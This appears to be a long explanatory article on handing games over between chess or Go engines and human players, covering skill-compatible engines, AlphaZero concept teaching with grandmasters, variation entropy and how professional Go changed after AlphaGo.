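Unlike Leela, all three engines built for weaker partners trick the opposing junior. The expector also helps its own partner more than Leela does, mostly when the opposing senior moves between the two of them, but the attuned agent doesn't clearly do so. Hamade and colleagues think that when the opposing junior is about to reply, the expector tends to set a trap for it instead.

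The expector's advantage over Leela is 1.65 points in tricking and about 1.04 points in helping (the average of 1.76 in one case and 0.31 in the other). So tricking contributes more than helping on average, but the contribution from helping is substantial.

The researchers checked this by building two restricted versions of the expector. The first looks only one half-move ahead, so it considers how the opponents might go wrong but not how its own junior will continue. The second assumes that Leela makes all of the opponents' moves, so it can only help its junior, not trick opponents. The first scored 62.5% and the second 57%, compared with 66.5% for the full version. Tricking alone therefore achieves about three quarters of the full version's gain over an even score (12.5 of 16.5 points), and helping alone achieves about two fifths (7 of 16.5). The separate gains add up to more than the full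 version's gain because the expector often has to choose between tricking and helping.

The 57% score is the relevant one for judging whether a human could take over. It corresponds to an advantage of about 50 Elo points, compared with 120 for the headline score. Even so, the pure helper was still playing against a team with a weak junior, who may have responded badly to some of its moves by accident. A better test, which Hamade and colleagues did not run, would have the teams play against Leela without a junior, so that there would be nobody to trick.

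#### Steering the game

The tree agent works differently, getting most of its effect from steering the game towards certain kinds of position and much less from individual traps. In a separate analysis, the researchers gave Leela and the tree agent the same positions and measured how much Maia lost with its reply. In positions that Leela's team had reached, Maia lost 3.60 points after Leela's move and 3.89 after the tree agent's. In positions that the tree agent's team had reached, it lost 4.50 and 4.85. Maia's loss therefore varied by about 0.3 points depending on which senior had just moved, compared with 0.9 or more depending on which team had reached the position.

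In hand and brain, where the tree agent was the best of the three, its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse. Maia lost 3.55 points per move with the tree agent as its brain, and would have lost 3.29 in the same positions if it had chosen freely. But it would have lost 3.75 choosing freely in the positions that Leela's team faced, so the tree agent's partner had easier positions than its opponents, and this outweighed the harm from the tree agent's choices. When the tree agent led its partner to play the agent's preferred move instead of another, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 after a similar correction by Leela, so some of the tree agent's success in this format also comes from tricking its opponents.

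#### Is a move that others can follow an understandable one?

Hamade and colleagues suggest using their test to define interpretability. An engine's move would be interpretable if and only if a weaker player can find an effective follow-up. Nobody has to explain the move, which is helpful in chess because some strong moves may not have a short explanation.

But a player can pass the test without understanding the engine's choices. If an engine exchanges nearly all the pieces and leaves an ending in which every sensible move wins, its partner will do well without knowing why the engine chose that ending. The test measures whether the partner can carry on, which is what matters for a handover, but someone who also wanted to check whether the engine's plan was good would need more. The match scores are an even looser measure, since a trap can raise the team's score even if the partner doesn't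 understand it.

### When the partner is not the one the engine expects

The expector has an accurate model of the three other players, including the exact program that will be its partner. Nobody has such a model of a person, so Hamade and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong.

The researchers first varied the partner's strength. They built a second set of engines for Maia 1900, then paired each set with the partner the other set was built for. Both teams always had the same kind of junior partner.

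| Format | Engine built for | Actual juniors | Tree agent | Expector | Attuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | 41.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% |
| Coin flip | Maia 1900 | Maia 1100 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Hand and brain | Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | 52.5% | 45.5% | 37.5% |
| Hand and brain | Maia 1900 | Maia 1100 | 57.0% | 51.5% | 54.0% |

Engines built for a strong junior still did better than Leela when paired with a weak one, but engines built for a weak junior did worse than Leela in three of the six tests with a strong one. The researchers again attribute this to trickery. An engine built for Maia 1100 plays bad moves that a weak opposing junior is likely to fall for, and Maia 1900 often doesn't fall for them. An engine built for Maia 1900 only misses some traps that would have worked on Maia 1100. If this is right, the asymmetry might disappear, or even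 reverse, for an engine designed only to help its partner.

The next test is more relevant to real people. Hamade and colleagues used 23 versions of Maia as the juniors, each trained to imitate one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. The expector didn't have these individual models, so it used the general Maia version closest to the player's rating. The expector's median score was 53.3%. After 3,000 games with each player model, it was significantly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23, and the other five results showed no significant difference.

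So a general model of players at the right level is enough to gain something with most individuals. But 3.3 points above an even score is only a fifth of the 16.5 points that the expector gained when it knew its partner exactly. The researchers also built expectors around the individual models of two players:

| Player imitated | Expector using the general Maia 1900 | Expector using the player's own model |
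|---|---|---|
| Player A, rated 1650 | 57% | 68% |
| Player B, rated 1950 | 53% | 66.5% |

Adding an accurate model of the individual player seems to improve results more than the whole method does without one. Part of this gain presumably comes from knowing the opposing junior's weaknesses, because both teams used the same player model.

The most serious failure came with a partner of a different style. The researchers weakened an old version of Stockfish until it was about as strong as Maia 1100, but its moves are quite different from those of Maia and every other engine in the experiment. With this junior, the expector and the attuned agent built for Maia both scored 44%, so they were worse partners than Leela, which doesn't take its partner into account at all. Designing them for a partner of the same strength didn't help when the actual partner made different kinds of mistakes.

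The expector recovered to 55% when the researchers gave it a model of the weakened Stockfish. The attuned agent reached only 51%, one point above even, after they retrained it on games with the new junior. The training may be at fault, because the researchers reused the settings that had worked for Maia. Still, the result makes the attuned agent, which they consider the most practical of the three, look less adaptable than hoped.

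Humans are surely closer to Maia than to the weakened Stockfish, since Maia learned from human games. But a tired or confused person who has just taken over from an engine may not play like the average Lichess user with the same rating. If the model is wrong in such situations, the results with the weakened Stockfish suggest that a normal engine could be the safer choice.

### Interruptions and permanent handovers

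When a fair coin decides who moves, the junior's turns come in runs of two on average, and the chance that it has to make all of the team's next six moves is 1 in 64. The senior soon returns and can repair some of the damage, but a person who takes over for good has no such help.

The expector is well suited to short interruptions but badly suited to long ones. It accounts for only one move by its junior, then relies on Leela's evaluation, which assumes that an engine will play the rest. If a win needed six forced moves in a row, as in the two-position example, the expector would allow for a mistake only on the first. This fits the negative indirect effect in the table, where the expector's junior does slightly worse than Leela's when the expector hasn't moved recently.

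The tree agent has the opposite profile. It uses Maia's predictions at every level of its search, so it estimates what a position is worth to a weak player who has to carry on from there, at least against other weak players. It also has the largest indirect effect. It may therefore be the better model for a permanent handover, even though the expector beat it by ten points in the coin-flip games.

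The tree agent is far too weak to reach a good position against a strong opponent by itself. Leela could propose several good moves and the tree agent could choose among them, much as the managers choose between two players' moves. To test this, researchers would have the combined engine play the first 20 or 30 moves and Maia the rest, and vary when the handover happens. Hamade and colleagues tested only seniors that stay involved throughout the game, and Leela was the only strong opponent.

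### Human partners

Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work. The small experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, in which club players continued alone after a single engine move, comes close to such a test. However, it used only one engine move per game, while a skill-compatible engine would shape the whole position. A match in which people replace Maia as the juniors would provide much stronger evidence, but none seems to have been played by the autumn of 2026.

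Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied hand-and-brain chess with human players. They recruited 21 players from a local club, rated from 400 to 2200. Each played a full game with Maia, set to a strength of 1500, as a partner against a Chess.com bot rated about the same as the participant. On every turn, the participants chose whether to name the piece or make the move. They knew their partner was an AI, but not which one or how strong it was.

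The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, an average score of 0.71. This doesn't show that the partnership helped. The participants didn't play the same bots alone, so the study lacks the baseline that Ciancarini and Pareschi recommend, and Maia was much stronger than some participants and much weaker than others. Maia at 1500 is also far below superhuman strength, so the study provides little evidence about how people would cope with a much stronger partner's ideas.

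It does give some information about changing roles mid-game. Participants switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. In positions that were still undecided, the team's moves lost an average of 0.79 pawns after a switch and 0.60 when the roles stayed the same. Adjusted for differences between players, the loss was 29% larger after a switch. Perhaps switching interrupts a player's train of thought, or perhaps people switch when they have run out of ideas. Positions before a switch didn't differ significantly from other positions on a measure of how critical they were, which is weak evidence against the idea that people simply switched in critical positions.

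The interviews are more interesting for handovers. Some participants liked it when Maia named the piece because this left them fewer moves to consider. But one wondered whether there was some deeper reasoning behind Maia's choice, and another reported second-guessing a little after seeing it. The professionals at Wuzhen had much the same experience, except that AlphaGo's choices did have deeper reasoning behind them. One participant became convinced that Maia was playing worse and worse on purpose, and another thought that it could make good decisions but sometimes chose not to. Nargund and colleagues measured average trust at 3 out of 6.

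That could become a problem for skill-compatible engines. To help the team, the expector and the tree agent choose moves that are worse than the best available. A strong human partner might take these moves for mistakes and stop relying on the engine, or start to correct it. The partner would then no longer behave like the player the engine had planned for. Maia, as the junior partner, never reacts this way because it does not assess its partner.

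The evidence that an engine can adapt to real people is better outside board games. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an agent for a cooperative cooking game that adjusts to what its partner is doing. In a controlled study with human partners, teams with this agent earned 22 to 47% more than teams with a competing one. The game has no opposing team, so none of the gain can come from tricking opponents. But both cooks work at the same time, and neither has to finish alone what the other has started.

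## Chess masters in positions chosen by engines

Most of the experiments on shared control used a program as the weaker player, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested people in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). To learn whether AlphaZero has ideas that humans lack, and whether humans can learn them, they asked four of the world's top grandmasters to find its moves in positions that illustrate its more unusual ideas. The first round of tests also shows how often the best human players find the engine's continuation without help.

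### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but its network still encodes many human chess concepts. The network processes a position in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many of these concepts from those numbers.

The overlap with human ideas may shrink in the deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its better play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

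Schut and colleagues looked for ideas without deciding beforehand what they might be. AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and other lines that it considers worse. Let z⁺ₜ be the numbers in one layer after t half-moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the numbers after t half-moves of a worse one. The researchers look for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

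where the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Setting all the weights to zero would satisfy this trivially, so that solution doesn't count. Of the others, the method prefers the one with the smallest weights in total, which leaves most of them at zero.

For example, suppose a layer had only three numbers, (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) in the preferred line and (0.3, 0.6, 0.2) in the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give 0.9 and 0.3, so they satisfy the condition. The candidate concept is whatever the first number stands for, which AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds plans that prevent something.

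The main layer the researchers used has 16,384 numbers, so many lists of weights will fit a position by chance. They reduced this problem by also comparing the preferred line with worse lines that branch off from it later, and then filtered the candidates.

They searched for concepts in positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The earlier version trained on some of these positions and had to do better on others that it hadn't seen. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it significantly less. The test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

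The last filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions into the network and counted the independent directions in which the resulting numbers varied. In the main layer, positions from grandmaster games gave 7,857 directions and positions from AlphaZero's games gave 8,269, about 5% more. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters.

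"Novel" here means that the idea is poorly represented in human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them. People might understand such an idea but rarely get a chance to use it. Only a test with people could show whether they would recognise it.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

All four players had held a world championship title, and the researchers kept them anonymous. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they solved the puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no names or explanations for the concepts. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random.

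The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives the time limits as two hours, one hour and two hours. A two-hour limit gave a player with twelve puzzles about ten minutes for each, so these weren't blitz decisions.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
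| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The last row and the changes are calculated from the scores. The published table gives grandmaster 4 a gain of only 6 points, which doesn't match the fractions beside it.

Without help, these players found AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time. After studying its solutions for an hour, they found it nearly half the time, gaining about three tenths of what they had been missing (22 of 75 percentage points).

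The researchers selected positions where even a slightly weaker AlphaZero chose a different move, so the 25% does not estimate how often a grandmaster finds the engine's move in general. The puzzles also illustrated concepts that a neural network had already been able to learn, so the improvement may be larger than it would be for a random selection of engine ideas.

The experiment also counted any move that AlphaZero hadn't chosen as wrong, though some of those moves may have been almost as good. The scores alone therefore don't measure how much the grandmasters would have lost by playing their own moves. To measure a handover loss, someone would have to have the grandmasters and AlphaZero each play the positions out against a strong opponent.

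### Three of AlphaZero's plans

In one published example, White's queen and rooks stand ready to attack a weakened black king. Schut and colleagues expect that most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes a long time and gives Black a chance to regroup, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A human who took over here and continued the attack would lose that advantage.

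The second example starts with a bishop move. The grandmaster wanted to put the bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provokes the pawn move h6, and only then retreats to e3. The position is now exactly the one the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn has moved. The difference matters a few moves later:

10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4

White has given up the queen, traditionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White stands better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing without that pawn.

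This engine move would probably do little harm at a handover. After the retreat to e3, the grandmaster would have almost the position they had chosen themselves. They could ignore the queen sacrifice and play normal chess, though they would miss an opportunity.

In the third example, AlphaZero plays its queen to d2. The grandmaster could give sensible reasons for this move, which stops a black knight from reaching e4 and protects a pawn. But AlphaZero's line continues for another eleven moves. White sacrifices a pawn in front of its king on move 26, another pawn on move 28, and a knight for a pawn on move 30, and has the better position on move 32. The grandmaster called the first of these sacrifices "not natural".

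As in the pair Go game at Wuzhen, a strong player can approve of a move without knowing how to follow it up. This matters more when the ordinary plan doesn't work either, as in the first position.

The second and third examples illustrate the same concept, but as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't obvious what they have in common. They tried to relate the concept to familiar ones and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but these links don't describe it well. One grandmaster still improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept, so perhaps people can learn such an idea from examples even when nobody can put it into words.

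### Did they learn AlphaZero's ideas?

The players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero.

That standard error looks much too small. If the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven, which is still decent evidence that the scores really rose.

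Much of the gain also comes from grandmaster 1. Without that player, the scores rise from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. Grandmaster 1 probably had bad luck in the first round, since a player of that class would usually get at least one of twelve right. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

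Even if the improvement is real, the players might have learned something simpler than AlphaZero's concepts. By the third phase each had seen at least a dozen positions in which the answer was often a move they would normally reject. A player who noticed this could start by distrusting the natural move. Schut and colleagues mention the possibility, but argue that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and so have less to gain from such a hint. That is plausible, although the score of 0 out of 12 suggests that at least one player wasn't considering the right moves.

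A control group would have helped. When the researchers taught the neural network, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, but they did nothing equivalent with the grandmasters. There are few world champions to recruit, but each player could have served as their own control by seeing the solutions for two concepts and not for a third. If a player had then improved equally on all three, the improvement would have had nothing to do with the particular concepts. It could have come from practice with the puzzles or from a general feeling for AlphaZero's style.

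Someone who has to take over from an engine would benefit more from a general feeling for its style, because that would also help in positions the lesson didn't cover. But the experiment ended with the third phase, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted even a day.

### When the preparation runs out

Grandmasters go through a sort of handover in nearly every serious game. According to TechSpot, they often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine. The ordinary tournament games that Krakowski and colleagues collected lasted 40 moves on average, so in a game of that length, a player must find the remaining half to three quarters of the moves without help.

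This is about as easy as a handover can be. The players choose the line, study it at home for as long as they like, and know roughly where their preparation will end. Their opponent is also a human without an engine.

Top players rarely have a large advantage when their preparation ends, because their opponents have prepared too. TechSpot reports that many of the memorised lines lead to equal positions if both sides play precisely. In the 2018 world championship match, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana played 12 slow games over more than 50 hours and drew every one. The chess journalist Peter Doggers told Bloomberg that players had given up on getting clear advantages from the opening and were looking for surprises instead.

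A surprise can be worth a good deal even in a position that the engine considers equal. Take two equally strong players. One has memorised the next six moves, and the other has to find them at the board, with a 5% chance of a serious mistake each time. The unprepared player gets through all six with a probability of 0.95^6, or about 0.74. If the prepared player scores 0.5 in that case and 0.8 otherwise, their expected score is

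0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.58

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one Doggers describes. Both players have to take over from their engines during the same game. Each tries to make the other take over earlier and in a harder position, and benefits from the other's handover loss.

Playing a little-studied line doesn't always work. At the 2024 Candidates, Praggnanandhaa won his game with a move that the commentator Peter Leko said he hadn't seen in 25 years. Nakamura also chose a little-studied line in that tournament, which is considered weaker in opening theory, and only drew.

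An article on Lichess describes an opening line that the engine rates poorly for White. In the site's database of master games, White wins 30% of the games from that position and loses 10%, an average score of 0.60. The players who chose this line presumably knew it better than their opponents, so the figure reflects their preparation as well as the position. Anyone who searches a large database for surprising lines will also find some that did well by luck.

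We would most like to know how often a master who leaves preparation with a clear advantage goes on to win, but no large study seems to have measured this. Clock records should make it possible, since a player who has been replying at once and suddenly thinks for fifteen minutes has probably reached the end of their preparation. Researchers could take the games in which the engine put that player ahead by, say, one pawn at that moment, and compare the results with those from equally good positions that arose in ordinary human play.

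Even this comparison would be slightly biased against the human-chosen positions, because a player who has used ten minutes for 20 moves has more time left than one who has been thinking since move 5. The researchers would also have to match the clock times.

#### Knowing the moves and knowing the plan

Better access to engine analysis hasn't made everyone equally well prepared. In a column for ChessBase, the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman recalls that Bobby Fischer and later Kasparov were far ahead of their rivals in the opening, and writes that computers have raised the standard further. According to a chess book from New In Chess, beginners and grandmasters now have the same databases and the same nearly perfect assistant, but the quality of their preparation still varies enormously.

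One reason may be that people use the engine for different things. Lichess' *The Power of a Plan* quotes the American grandmaster Sam Shankland, who says the main purpose of opening preparation is to understand the plans for the middlegame. The article's example is the Semi-Slav Defence, where Black plans to bring a knight to d7 and then advance a pawn to e5. A player who knows this still has a plan if the opponent leaves the memorised line on move 9.

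Philidor's method serves the same purpose in the ending of queen against rook. But Shankland's advice works only when the engine's line follows a plan that a person can state. The advice would have been hard to apply to AlphaZero's queen retreat, because a student who had learned the usual plan for such positions would have attacked the king.

### How much of an engine's line can a player follow?

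An engine's evaluation comes with a line of best moves for both sides, which chess programmers call the principal variation. If a player can't follow the line, the evaluation may not mean much to them. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) proposes a way to measure how hard such a line is to find.

Let Δ be the difference between the engine's evaluations of the best and the second-best move, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). Let Δ₀ describe how fine a difference the player can detect. Barthelemy considers only these two moves and assumes that the player finds the better one with probability

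p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

If the moves are equally good, p is 0.5. If the difference equals Δ₀, p is 0.73, and for much larger differences it approaches 1. Multiplying these probabilities over n half-moves gives the chance of finding the whole line, including the opponent's best replies. The variation entropy is

S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Each additional bit of entropy halves the chance of finding the line. Entropy ranges from 0, when every move is obvious, to n, the number of choices, when each one is a coin flip. Barthelemy looks at 8 half-moves and treats anything above 4 bits, a chance of less than 1 in 16, as hard for people to handle.

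He sets Δ₀ to 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners, based on an earlier study of how players choose moves. If the best move is 30 centipawns better than the second-best at every step, the formula gives:

| Player | Chance of the best move at each step | Chance of the whole line | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Intermediate | 0.65 | 0.03 | 5.0 |
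| Beginner | 0.57 | 0.01 | 6.4 |

Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship in Samarkand, using Stockfish 16. For beginners, the average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. For experts, it started around 4 bits, fell during the middlegame, and rose again after about 50 moves by each side.

For beginners and intermediate players, lines above 4 bits were common whether the position was level or one side was as much as four pawns ahead. For experts, such lines occurred mainly when neither side led by more than one pawn, but those positions made up 64% of the total. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations are often of limited practical use, especially to non-experts.

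The conclusion is plausible, but all the games were between elite players, and the skill levels are just three values of Δ₀ in the formula. The study therefore shows how often a player would fail to keep finding good moves if people chose moves as the formula assumes, but it can't confirm that they do.

#### Hard to find, or costly to miss?

The measure also counts many choices as difficult even though they hardly matter. With equal gaps at every step, an expert's entropy goes above 4 bits only when the best move is less than about 9 centipawns better than the second-best. An expert who picked the second-best move at all four of their turns would fail to follow the engine's line, but would lose only around a third of a pawn and still have a perfectly good position. This probably explains much of the peak in level positions, where several moves are often about equally good.

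Barthelemy's formula is more misleading in the opposite case, where one move is far better than the rest. In the invented position A from the beginning, White wins only by playing six forced moves, and every other move loses. The gap between the best and second-best moves is enormous each time, so the formula gives White's choices an entropy close to zero and rates them as easy. Blunder potential, the share of legal moves that worsen the result, would rate the same choices as extremely dangerous.

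Barthelemy assumes that most players won't miss a move that is far better than the alternatives. This is true when the move takes back a queen. It is much less convincing for AlphaZero's retreat to c1, which was the only way to keep the advantage but which Schut and colleagues expect most players to miss. A large gap means that a mistake would be serious, but whether a person will make it also depends on what the right move looks like, which neither measure takes into account.

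Models trained on human games can do better here, because they learn from the moves people played and the results they got. But the model that Narayanan and colleagues used to pick moves for club players helped only those rated below 2000. Far fewer games are available from grandmasters than the hundreds of millions played by amateurs, and in nearly all of those games humans reached the positions without an engine. Such a model therefore has the least data on the case that matters most here, a very strong player in a position that no human would have chosen.

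## Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players rarely inherit positions from an engine either, but their games can show whether people who train with a superhuman engine still play well without one. Most professionals have studied with engines since 2017. The rules forbid engines during professional games, so every tournament tests what the players can do alone. If training with an engine had weakened their judgement, the game records should show it.

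Play before and after the arrival of superhuman engines is easier to compare in Go than in chess because the change was sudden. Go programs played at amateur level until AlphaGo. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing its 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol at 1 in 10,000. In 2017 AlphaGo beat the world number one, Ke Jie, by three games to none. Ke Jie said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat the version that had defeated Ke Jie by 89 games to 11.

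Professionals couldn't train with AlphaGo because DeepMind had published a paper about it but hadn't released the program. According to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), they got the chance to train with such a program in February 2017, when the Go program Leela (which shares its name with the chess engine) adopted similar methods. Leela Zero, which was based on AlphaGo Zero, came out a few months later, and South Korea's national team trained with it.

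### Seventy-one years of moves on one scale

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023) examined over 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, the researchers used the engine KataGo to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. They used the same engine for all the games, so moves from 1955 and 2020 are on the same scale.

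After 2016 the professionals' moves became clearly better. They also played more novel moves, ones that didn't appear in earlier records of the same position. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) adds that more novelty went together with better decisions once the new engines were available. Both studies interpret this as a sign that engines helped players find unexplored strategies.

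But a move that is new to the human records needn't be the player's own idea. When professionals start to copy an engine's favourite opening, each continuation counts as novel the first time it appears in their games. KataGo will also rate these continuations highly, because it learned in much the same way as the engine the players copied. So we would expect a link between novelty and quality whether the players were inventing good moves or memorising them.

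KataGo's estimates also measure only E(s), the value of the position to the engine. To find out whether the improvement is useful to humans, we need to know whether it helps them win games.

### Better openings, especially for the young

Choi and colleagues studied 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019 and used Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of each. Before February 2017, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards, this loss was 0.756 points smaller on average, an improvement of about 30%.

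Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves. If the losses on those moves add up, a professional used to lose about 37 points in the opening (15 moves × 2.47 points) and now loses about 26. The opponent lost roughly as much, so nobody noticed how large the losses were until an engine could measure them.

The improvement built up gradually. Before the release, move quality was rising by only 0.007 points per quarter. In the first quarter after the release, the gain was about 0.2 points, and it then grew by about 0.12 points per quarter. If players had found only one good trick, they would probably have improved faster and then stopped.

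The engines could have influenced every professional, and nobody recorded how much each player used them, so Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, although the two groups had followed the same trend before the release. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where people had searched for AlphaGo far less often. The release in 2015 of Crazy Stone, a much weaker Go program, produced no improvement, so having a computer to practise against wasn't enough by itself.

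Each of these comparisons has weaknesses, since young players differ from old ones in more than their use of engines. But together they make the timing hard to explain without engines. Players at all levels benefited, with the top tenth reducing their losses by up to 45% and the weakest fifth by up to 49%.

#### Did it win games?

Young players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Some of this increase is due to ageing. The researchers grouped players by their age in February 2017, so a 17-year-old in 2015 had become a more experienced 21-year-old by 2019, while a 45-year-old had turned 49.

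When Choi and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the players, the gain shrank to 2.4 percentage points, or about 17 Elo points between equal opponents. They attribute 19% of that gain to better moves in the opening. Better openings therefore seem to help only a little in games between humans. That is plausible, because the lead after 30 moves is small and both players still have plenty of time to make mistakes.

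### The same few corners

Go players usually start in the corners, where they have long used standard sequences called joseki. A good joseki gives both sides a fair result, so players can learn it once and use it for years. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these sequences from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fight.

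| Corner patterns in professional games | Before engines | After engines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Concentration index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |
| Equally common patterns that would give this index | about 200 | about 20 |
| Share of the most popular pattern of the engine era | almost 0% | up to 18.7% |

The concentration index (the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to describe markets) is

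H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is the share of games in which players use one pattern. If there were 20 patterns and each had a share of 0.05, H would be 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. The third row of the table is 1/H. By this measure, professionals now use a tenth of the variety they had before.

The top players changed their choice of patterns the most. In 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 67% of the patterns used by the top tenth of players and 53% of those used by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten patterns had made up 4% and 2%. Choi and colleagues think the best players copy more because an engine doesn't explain its moves, and it takes a very strong player to work out what to do next. Weaker players still gained slightly more in move quality, as they had bigger mistakes to correct.

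#### How new is the uniformity?

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports a less dramatic change, based on 118,348 games played since 1600. It looks mainly at the first two moves, one by each side. Their variety was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and rose somewhat when the engines arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years the year-to-year changes had returned to their earlier size. The third to fifth moves showed a similar pattern.

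The two findings are consistent because they concern different parts of the opening. The first two moves mostly decide which corner points the players occupy, while the patterns in the other study describe how they fight over a corner. Players could keep choosing the same starting points and still change nearly everything they did afterwards.

Beheim also shows that conformity in Go is much older than engines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised a popular eighth move with a respectable record, and it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. Variety also fell before engines, as the internet joined many small communities of players into a few large ones. Players were therefore already used to following an authority when they began to follow engines.

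Uniform openings may even help a player who has to continue without an engine. A professional who repeatedly reaches the same 20 or so patterns gets a lot of practice at playing on from them, but less experience with other positions. The figures on openings don't show how large that drawback is.

### Understanding or memory?

Memorising an engine's opening gives a player no direct help once the opponent leaves the line, but understanding why the engine's moves work should also improve the player's later moves. The two explanations therefore predict different play in the later part of the game.

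Choi and colleagues' study of move quality found the largest gains in the first 30 moves, and smaller average gains as they included more of the game. Over moves 1 to 30, young players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older ones. Over moves 1 to 180, the difference was only 0.050. A player makes 15 moves in the shorter stretch and 90 in the longer one, so the total extra gain was

moves 1–30: 15 × 0.203 ≈ 3.0 points

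moves 1–180: 90 × 0.050 = 4.5 points

That leaves 1.5 points for the 75 moves a player makes from move 31 to move 180, or 0.02 points per move. The young players' extra gain per move was thus about ten times as large in the opening as later, and two thirds of the total came from the first 30 moves.

This is roughly what we would expect if they had mostly memorised openings, but it doesn't rule out understanding. Choi and colleagues argue that players have the most to learn at the beginning, when the board is nearly empty and nobody can calculate far enough to compare the options. Later there are fewer sensible moves, and professionals were already good at judging them. The calculation compares only young players with old ones, so it misses any later improvement that both groups shared. The 0.02 is also the small difference between two uncertain estimates, so the true value could be zero.

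The scale may also hide some progress. Once one side is clearly winning, even a poor move barely changes the chance of winning, so better play in those positions makes little difference on this scale.

#### The engine's first choice

After the release, the share of moves that matched Leela Zero's first choice also rose by 3.1 percentage points more among young players than among older ones. For moves among its top five choices, the difference was only 1.8 points. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so young players gained about one extra first-choice move every two games relative to older players (15 × 0.031 = 0.47). Some of these replaced moves that were already among the engine's top five.

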